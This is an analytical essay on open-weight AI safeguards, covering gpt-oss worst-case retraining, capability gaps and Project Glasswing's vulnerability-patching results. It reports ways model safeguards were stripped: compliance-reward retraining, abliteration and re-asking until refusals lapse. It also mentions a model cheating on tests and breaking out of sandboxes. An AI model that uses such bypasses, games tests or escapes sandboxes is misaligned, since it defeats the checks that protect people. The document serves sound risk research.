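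This is probably the best argument for safeguards that only delay misuse, because it holds even if misuse never fades. It requires only that rival models keep appearing, and Casper observes that a new leading open-weight model has appeared every few weeks since January 2025. OpenAI applied a version of the argument to its own models in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

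### OpenAI's tests before the release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August.

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's researchers considered this inadequate because anyone can retrain the model, so in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* they retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more who couldn't build a model of this quality from scratch. Most studies of tamper resistance assume an attacker who spends a tiny fraction of that amount.

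Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without damaging its general ability. The researchers then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and to solve 264 hacking puzzles from student and public competitions.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. The High level is meant to limit the danger of the model itself, so only the second question takes into account the other open models that attackers could use instead.

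The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the retrained model's biology results.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
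| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Significantly better than its rivals |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

In cybersecurity, the retrained model never beat o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Retraining hardly helped, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks and mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them.

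OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model stayed below the High threshold even after this retraining. The researchers judged that the model might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and OpenAI released it.

### How much the comparison proves

The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over its rivals, because the researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the others. When they tested the published gpt-oss without a browser, which is the fairest match, another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most tests. The exception was the troubleshooting test, where even the published gpt-oss beat its rivals on problems that experts had written from their own laboratory work and that can't be looked up online. So the rivals could not fully replace gpt-oss on one of the tests closest to practical work.

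The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. OpenAI runs o3 on its own servers, so it is a poor alternative for a criminal who wants to work unobserved. That gpt-oss is weaker than o3 also isn't very reassuring. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, notes that o3 was close to the High threshold and had passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests.

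METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight adopted and one partly addressed. The partly addressed one asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them, so outsiders can see the scores but not how close they came to the thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could recommend only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days, and did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

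An attacker might also get more out of the model than OpenAI did. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. They doubt that restoring them would help quickly, because halving several biology data sets hadn't visibly changed the model's biology scores. METR's remit also didn't cover a better-resourced group, such as a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

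### How soon a rival arrives

When gpt-oss came out, other available models already matched its general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability score, which is 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b, 142.2 for DeepSeek's May 2025 model and 145.8 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The margins of error overlap, but these scores are no evidence that gpt-oss was ahead. Its marginal harm outside biology was probably close to zero from the start.

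Alibaba published Qwen3 Thinking on 25 July, while OpenAI was delaying gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in mid-July, there would have been one fewer strong rival to compare it with, so the wait alone made the model look safer without making its abilities any less dangerous. Özcan and colleagues object to judging releases this way because it ties the decision to "a moving target".

If a company published the best model in the world, it would have no open-weight equal, and a safeguard could matter until one appeared. The gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones suggests how long that would take. Epoch AI put this gap at four months on average in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyberattacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months that July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight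 models* lists a newer estimate from October.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Open models trail by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On long simulated attacks, it matched only a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

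The true gap may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which would make it nearly eight months. It also warns that private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade their performance and exaggerate the gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

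### Whether an open model has matched Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because it was unusually good at breaking into software. In July, the co-founder of the security company Semgrep was still confident that no open-weight model came near it at turning software flaws into working attacks, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

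Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model produced working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily explain the difference. Anthropic ran the tests and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in warning people about the model. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's refusals by abliteration while preserving most of its normal performance.

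Other tests place GLM-5.3 further back. Epoch AI estimates its lag at six to seven months. The model completed three of the 13 attack scenarios run by the security company Irregular. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), that was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it had seen similar progress in closed models since GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Irregular also found that the model had drawn on code memorized in training in about 80% of the successful bug-finding runs it reviewed, so benchmarks built on public code may overstate the model's ability.

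GLM-5.3 has therefore probably caught up with Mythos Preview at one important task, about four months after Anthropic's announcement, but it is unclear whether it has caught up overall. Closed models have also improved since then. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, but the result suggests that wrongdoers with only open-weight models still lack some capabilities that the newest closed models have.

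### Lambert's case against alarm

In April 2026, Nathan Lambert responded to the alarm over Mythos by noting in Interconnects that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. He called the 6 to 18 months that open models take to reproduce a closed model's abilities "a total blessing", because the delay lets people study a capability before it spreads. He also guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take around 100 data-centre chips and cost about $10,000 a day, which few attackers could afford.

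The argument about cost has weakened. AISI estimated that an entire simulated attack with GLM-5.2, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 at the developer's prices, and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. An attacker who rents a hosted model by the token doesn't have to pay for the hardware. But renting gives the hosting company a chance to notice the misuse, so the cost of running the model privately still matters to careful criminals.

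Lambert went further that autumn, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached that level and little seemed to have changed a month later. A run of serious software vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may undersell a costly period of repair. He still expects attacks to grow faster rather than jump suddenly, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in harming somebody.

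A month without reported misuse is weak evidence that an open model is safe, since most known cases of misuse have come to light many months after the model's release. The October disclosures are also weak evidence that one is unsafe, because defenders disclose flaws so that they get fixed, and can use closed models to find them. Lambert doesn't trace any of the October attacks to GLM-5.3.

Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, believes such models can fend off millions more attacks. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't.

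### What replacement does to the value of a safeguard

If a comparable rival is already available, even a perfect safeguard prevents almost no harm. Making gpt-oss impossible to retrain would not have hindered a hacker, who could have downloaded Qwen3 Thinking instead. In biology, where gpt-oss had a small lead, it might have prevented some misuse until another developer caught up. Nobody seems to have measured how long that took, although Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar general capability within weeks.

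A safeguard on a model that really is ahead of its rivals can do more, but only while the lead lasts. In the earlier example of a four-month lead, three months of protection covered 75% of the marginal harm and 5% of the total. Short protection therefore looks good for the developer, which gets most of the available benefit without solving the hard problem of durability, but much worse for the people the model might hurt.

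A rival with safeguards still counts if they are easy to remove, and at present they are. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### Pointing at the others

The problem with this argument is that every developer can make it. OpenAI could point to DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Alibaba, and the next developer can also point to gpt-oss. Suppose each new model scores 4 points higher than the last on a biology test, which is about the lead gpt-oss had over DeepSeek in SecureBio's tests. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after five releases the best available model is 20 points better. OpenAI's researchers warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

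Developers can fairly reply that none of them controls the total. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss to itself, wrongdoers would have used another model, and legitimate users would have lost a useful one. That seems right for gpt-oss, at least outside biology. The argument is much less convincing for a company whose model is well ahead of its rivals. It also leaves out how each release affects later decisions, since a published model becomes part of the baseline used to justify the next one.

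A fixed limit would prevent this drift, and OpenAI had one in the High level. But gpt-oss didn't test that limit, because the model fell below it and also had close rivals. The difficult case would be a model that reached High when an equally dangerous one was already public. Refusing to publish it would prevent little harm, but publishing it would mean that the limit applies only to the first developer to reach it.

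### If every developer used safeguards

Joint adoption would remove the unprotected rival. Suppose developer $i$ releases a model of a given ability in month $r_i$, with a safeguard that holds for $D_i$ months. Wrongdoers get that ability in month

$$T = \min_i\,(r_i + D_i)$$

which is the earliest date on which anybody's safeguard fails. The table returns to the fifteen developers who release equally capable models four months apart, with constant harm over 60 calendar months. It gives the share of total harm avoided.

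| Each safeguard holds for | Only the first developer uses one | Every developer uses one | Every developer except the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Three months | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Six months | 6.7% | 10% | 10% |
| One year | 6.7% | 20% | 13.3% |

Cooperation adds nothing in the top two rows, because the first developer's safeguard fails before the second developer releases anything. It helps only when safeguards last longer than the gap between releases. Refusal training seems to last about a week, so an agreement to use today's methods would do very little, however many companies signed it. Durable safeguards would be up to three times as useful with full cooperation, but one developer who stays out can undo much of the gain.

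The table covers a single level of ability, but developers keep releasing stronger models. If all of them protected every release, wrongdoers would always be using somewhat older models. Suppose the harm people can do with the best available model doubles every year. A permanent three-month lag would then make harm about 16% lower on any given date for as long as the growth continued, and a one-week lag would make it 1.3% lower. This result is more hopeful than the table's, but it depends on every developer protecting every release.

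Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that set stricter conditions for releasing more capable models, with access to some weights limited to verified users. Governments are far from setting such standards. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but not open ones. Lambert argues that a country that bans open models would only give another country the lead. The open-weight models that did best in AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from China, so an agreement among American companies alone would leave out the developers whose releases currently determine when wrongdoers get a new ability.

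## Project Glasswing: what defenders did with a head start

Safeguards and agreements among developers can at best delay wrongdoers from getting a dangerous ability. Whether the delay prevents any harm depends largely on what defenders do in the meantime. Project Glasswing is probably the best-documented attempt to use such a delay. In it, Anthropic let selected defenders use a model with strong hacking abilities that it kept from the public.

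### The argument for buying time

Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper. An ability that once required a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone's hands, it has to watch more and more people with less and less success. Toner concludes that trying to block access indefinitely would be ineffective and bad for freedom.

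Toner still thinks misuse could be catastrophic, and wants people to prepare during the adaptation buffer, when they already know what wrongdoers will soon be able to do. In cybersecurity, defenders could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new AI abilities into common defensive software before attackers have equivalent ones, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Toner, who isn't a security expert, offers these only as illustrations.

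Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the date when an ability becomes widely available, which is all that delay-only protection does. Researchers can also forecast the ability sooner, so that defenders start earlier. In the earlier example of a countermeasure that takes 12 months to build and halves the harm, starting three months earlier reduces total harm from 36 units to 34.5, the same reduction a three-month safeguard gives. Better forecasting could therefore replace some tamper resistance, and retraining a model doesn't undo it.

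The buffer may still be too short, or the preparations too hard. Toner gives the example of overhauling the security practices of critical infrastructure. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without a new release. Toner is pessimistic even about adaptation if AI advances so quickly that several threats arrive within a few years.

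*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability at a given level of spread. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it harmfully, that use does some initial harm, and further damage follows. Tamper resistance acts on the spread, while adaptation acts on the last three stages through what the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy, respectively.

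Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers to make the stolen material less valuable (remedy). Fixing a software flaw is also defence, because the attacker still has the model but the attack no longer works.

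Bernardi and colleagues expect measures that target AI's development and spread to weaken over time. The computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. They also point out that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort, such as the speed limits and safety campaigns that were partly responsible for the fall in British pedestrian deaths.

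### Who got the model

Anthropic started Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using Claude Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

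Anthropic knew that defenders had little time. ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* quotes Anthropic's launch statement that defending the world's systems "might take years", while AI abilities would advance substantially within months. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, which meant December 2026 at the earliest. But the open-weight GLM-5.3 had probably caught up on one important task by August.

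According to the same June post, hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so the roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic has since widened access in stages. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's Claude Security product had begun using Mythos 5 to scan customers' code, giving them the findings but not the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November security professionals could apply for direct access and the public could use a version called Fable that blocks high-risk requests.

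### The first results

On 22 May, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, which this section calls serious. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Firefox was an exception, because for the partners as a whole Anthropic reported only how many serious flaws they had found, not how many they had fixed.

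Mozilla was well placed to benefit because it writes Firefox's code, employs people to repair it and decides when the next version ships. During work on Firefox 148, its staff asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one first. Anthropic sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in that version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6%) but only 1,094 as serious (62.4%). The model is therefore better at finding flaws than at judging how serious they are.

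By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14.2%). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count probably misses some patches. The reports were also adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down.

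According to the update, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched. The other 455 had been waiting for a patch for an unknown time and would raise the average once included.

Companies working on their own code did much better than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Claude Security came out, its customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. Having staff who could make the repairs mattered more here than having the strongest model. Anthropic attributes the companies' better results largely to their repairing their own code, while open-source fixes depend on volunteers and a slower process of private reporting.

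### The November figures

Anthropic publishes a dashboard that counts findings at each stage and a ledger that lists many of them individually, with details hidden until it is safe to reveal them. The dashboard of 2 November showed 37,966 findings (Anthropic, 2026). *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, many of them unchecked, to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629.

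A week later Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published a much harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity counted 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the meantime. The table shows shares recalculated from the published counts.

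| What the share measures | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked fixed in the ledger, of all findings | 217 of 37,966 | 0.57% |
| Marked fixed in the ledger, of those reported to maintainers | 217 of 5,083 | 4.3% |
| Patched according to the dashboard, of all findings | 629 of 37,966 | 1.7% |
| Patched according to the dashboard, of those reported to maintainers | 629 of 5,087 | 12.4% |
| Serious open-source flaws patched by May, of those reported | 75 of 530 | 14.2% |

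Press accounts confused some of these figures. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of all findings, but they are 0.57% of the 37,966 total. The article also says that Anthropic had reported almost 13% of 5,276 valid, unique findings to maintainers, but the number it gives, 4,866, is 92% of those 5,276 and 13% of all findings.

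The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is a fairer measure of how quickly maintainers work than the share of all findings, because maintainers cannot patch flaws that nobody has reported to them. The share of all findings still matters to the public, since a real flaw awaiting review is as dangerous as one awaiting a patch.

The choice between the ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 matters more. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two records and concluded that the 217 are the part of the 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger. In September VulnCheck had noticed a similar gap, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. The ledger then gained 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208, so Garrity's claim that fixes had stalled holds only for the ledger.

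Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before it reveals a flaw, but this delay alone can't explain why the ledger had only 217, because by November the wait had passed for all 421 patches from September. The dashboard is probably the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have patched, though it is Anthropic's count of its own project.

### Overloaded maintainers or a slow start

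VulnCheck's Garrity also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of this year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but we would also expect few exploited flaws if maintainers patched them before attackers knew about them. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need at least the exploitation rate for similar flaws reported by others.

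Garrity also saw the number of duplicates in the ledger rise from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and takes this as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as an entry that turns out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings. If outsiders already knew about a flaw, Anthropic withdraws the entry instead. It has withdrawn 419 entries, some for other reasons. Other people must sometimes find a flaw first, but the number of duplicates doesn't measure how often.

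The strongest part of the criticism concerns the burden on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rejecting 19 (76%) and confirming six as low-severity flaws. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that figure covers only the roughly 17% that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The curl results can't establish the overall rate, since they come from one project whose code may be unusually clean.

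Stenberg had a similar experience in May, when hours of checking reduced five supposedly confirmed flaws to one of low severity, according to Cornelißen. In late October, curl began requiring reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves the maintainers work, but anyone, including an attacker, can now read those reports as soon as they arrive.

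Anthropic accepts that fixes are lagging and blames a shortage of independent human reviewers, which it says limits how fast it can report flaws. It says it hasn't had the capacity to report many flaws that are already confirmed. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. It also said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. VulnCheck objects that this moves the checking from Anthropic to the volunteers it had promised to help.

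The public records also leave out what may be the largest benefit. Cornelißen points out that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and patch a flaw in their own software, the ledger doesn't record it. Since partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks, their private fixes could easily outnumber the 629 public ones. But outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic benefits if people assume it's true. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells data on software flaws and its article advertises its products.

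Careful checking before reporting seems to help. By its own count, Cornelißen's project has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with a demonstration that maintainers can reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small, and the method is slow. Anthropic could probably raise its 12.4% by sending fewer, better reports, but maintainers wouldn't necessarily fix more flaws in total.

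### How fast maintainers patch

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) counted 1,596 reports and 97 patches on 22 May. The patched share has since doubled from 6.1% to 12.4%, but maintainers patched only about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic sent them about 650 new reports a month. The number of reported but unpatched flaws therefore grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even with no new reports.

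These counts also allow a rough estimate of how fast defenders patch, which is an assumption in Commey's model. If the backlog grew steadily between those two dates, maintainers patched about 3% of it each month, so the average wait was about 30 months. Commey's baseline is 4.8 months. Substituting this rate and keeping Commey's other numbers lowers the chance that a maintainer finishes within a three-month delay from 42% to about 9%. A one-year delay raises it to 22%.

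The estimate is probably too high, because some of the unpatched reports describe nothing worth fixing. If half of them need no fix, the average wait is about 15 months, still three times Commey's figure. Serious flaws are presumably also patched sooner. But the calculation covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported, and leaves out the time before it reported them.

In October Anthropic (2026) wrote that it hadn't "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and announced a longer-term programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software. Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain during "Black October", and sees this as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to repair the internet. That may well be true, but their work would have helped more if they had started in April.

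### Why a patch isn't enough

A patch protects only the people who install it. The harm rate from a flaw depends on how many machines still run the old code, so it falls as users update, not when a maintainer publishes a fix. It stays down because an updated machine no longer has that flaw. Anthropic's glossary defines a flaw as patched once a fix has landed, and the dashboard includes a warning that users may not have installed it.

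Publishing a patch can even raise the danger temporarily, because anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The Atlantic Council cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. A similar Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3 suggests that people can now do some of this with an open-weight model.

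A simple model separates the work of maintainers from that of users. Suppose maintainers learn of a flaw in month 0 and publish a patch in month $s$. After that, half of the remaining unpatched machines update every $m$ months. Attackers gain the ability to exploit the flaw in month $T$. If harm is proportional to the number of unpatched machines and the patch came first, the total harm is

$$H = \int_T^\infty 2^{-(t-s)/m}\,dt = \frac{m}{\ln 2}\,2^{-(T-s)/m}$$

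counted in months of attacks on a world where nobody has updated. If the attackers come first, the harm is $(s - T) + m/\ln 2$. In the table, attackers gain the ability in month 4, or in month 7 if something delays them by three months.

| Patch published | Half of unpatched machines update every | Harm without the delay | Harm with the delay | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | 1 month | 0.36 | 0.05 | 88% |
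| Month 2 | 6 months | 6.9 | 4.9 | 29% |
| Month 12 | 1 month | 9.4 | 6.4 | 32% |
| Month 12 | 6 months | 16.7 | 13.7 | 18% |

When maintainers and users patch quickly, the delay prevents nearly all of the remaining harm, but that harm is small. When both are slow, it prevents ten times as much harm, but most of the harm still occurs. The realistic case is probably somewhere in between. According to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine, Moody's says exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If half of the unpatched machines update every three months and the patch comes out before attackers are ready, a three-month delay halves the harm.

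Often one group writes a patch and another has to install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but each manufacturer that built the library into a product still has to issue an update, and the product's owner has to install it. Cloudflare, by contrast, can update its own servers as soon as it has a fix.

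Newer models also find flaws that older ones missed. Help Net Security quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. A head start with one model therefore protects users mainly against attackers with a model of about the same strength. Before attackers get a better one, defenders need to have used one at least as good. This fits Toner's account, in which every new dangerous ability has its own buffer.

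### The difference from a safeguarded open release

Glasswing gives some support to the case for delay, because defenders found and fixed real flaws before the public had the model. But they could do so because they had the ability that Anthropic was withholding from everyone else. A safeguard built into public weights keeps that ability from defenders too. An engineer at a water company who downloads the model gets the same refusals or gaps in knowledge as a criminal.

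When somebody strips the safeguard and shares the result, attackers and defenders get the ability on the same day. In the model above, maintainers started work in month 0. If they can't find the flaw until the safeguard fails, a three-month delay also delays the patch by three months, and none of the harm in the table is avoided. The earlier use of Commey's formula for safeguards required that defenders be able to work while the safeguard holds. In cybersecurity, an open-weight safeguard is likely to break that condition, because finding a flaw to fix it takes nearly the same skill as finding it to exploit it.

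Defenders could still use a different model during the delay. If they have access to a strong closed model, the safeguards on an open release might give them more time to work with it. But the head start would then come from the closed model, and the safeguards would only lengthen it.

A developer could also give vetted defenders an unprotected copy of its open-weight model before releasing it, but one of them might leak it. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model appeared online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview through servers run by Anthropic and other companies, so they had no weights to leak.

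Because Anthropic runs the model itself, it can also treat users differently and correct its safeguards later. Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. The developer of an open-weight model can't ask the people running it whether they are defenders.

Some defences don't require a powerful model. In May Anthropic advised organisations to install updates faster, require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs, which all help even against undiscovered flaws. Defenders could do all of this during any delay that safeguards on an open model provided. But security agencies have recommended most of these measures for years, so a few more months would help only if the approaching danger led organisations to adopt them.

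## Biological misuse: rare attacks and defences that take years

In cybersecurity, a safeguard inside an open-weight model also holds back defenders, but most defences against biological attack don't depend on the protected model. Health agencies can stock masks and DNA manufacturers can check their orders while the safeguard is in place, so a delay is more likely to be useful here than in cybersecurity.

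Biological attacks are rare, and their timing is unrelated to product launches. The American anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people, killed five and led 32,000 to take preventive antibiotics, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. People most fear that AI will lead to something far larger, a deliberately started epidemic that kills hundreds of thousands. Such an epidemic may never happen, and nobody can estimate its harm rate by counting incidents, as the IWF does with abusive images.

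### A constant yearly chance

Suppose that the chance of such an attack is the same in every year, $p$, and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one attack in $n$ years is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 9.6%. A safeguard that removes one year of exposure lowers this to 8.6%. Removing three months lowers it only to 9.3%, and removing a week, which is roughly how long refusal training lasts, lowers it by about 0.02 percentage points.

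A one-year delay therefore removes about a tenth of the risk, but the potential harm is very large. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, a one-year delay saves about 900 lives on average, and a three-month delay saves about 230. A developer that could delay by three months without giving up much should probably do so, even though nearly all the risk would remain.

These figures assume that the danger ends on a fixed date, regardless of when the safeguard fails. If a model comes out at the start of 2027 and better defences end the danger at the start of 2037, a safeguard that lasts one year leaves nine dangerous years. But if the danger lasts ten years from the day the safeguard fails, it runs from the start of 2028 to the end of 2037, the chance of an attack is 9.6% again, and the delay has prevented nothing. If no defence ever ends the danger, an attack becomes almost certain in the long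 run, and a one-year delay raises the average wait from 100 years to 101.

Some attackers wouldn't wait, however. Several experts who spoke to The Irish Times for *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people. A group like that may fall apart, or the police may arrest its members, before anyone removes the safeguard. Its attack would then never happen, so delay can prevent some of the harm even if the dangerous period still comes later.

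### What forecasters think the chance is

The 1% is only an example, but it is close to some expert estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

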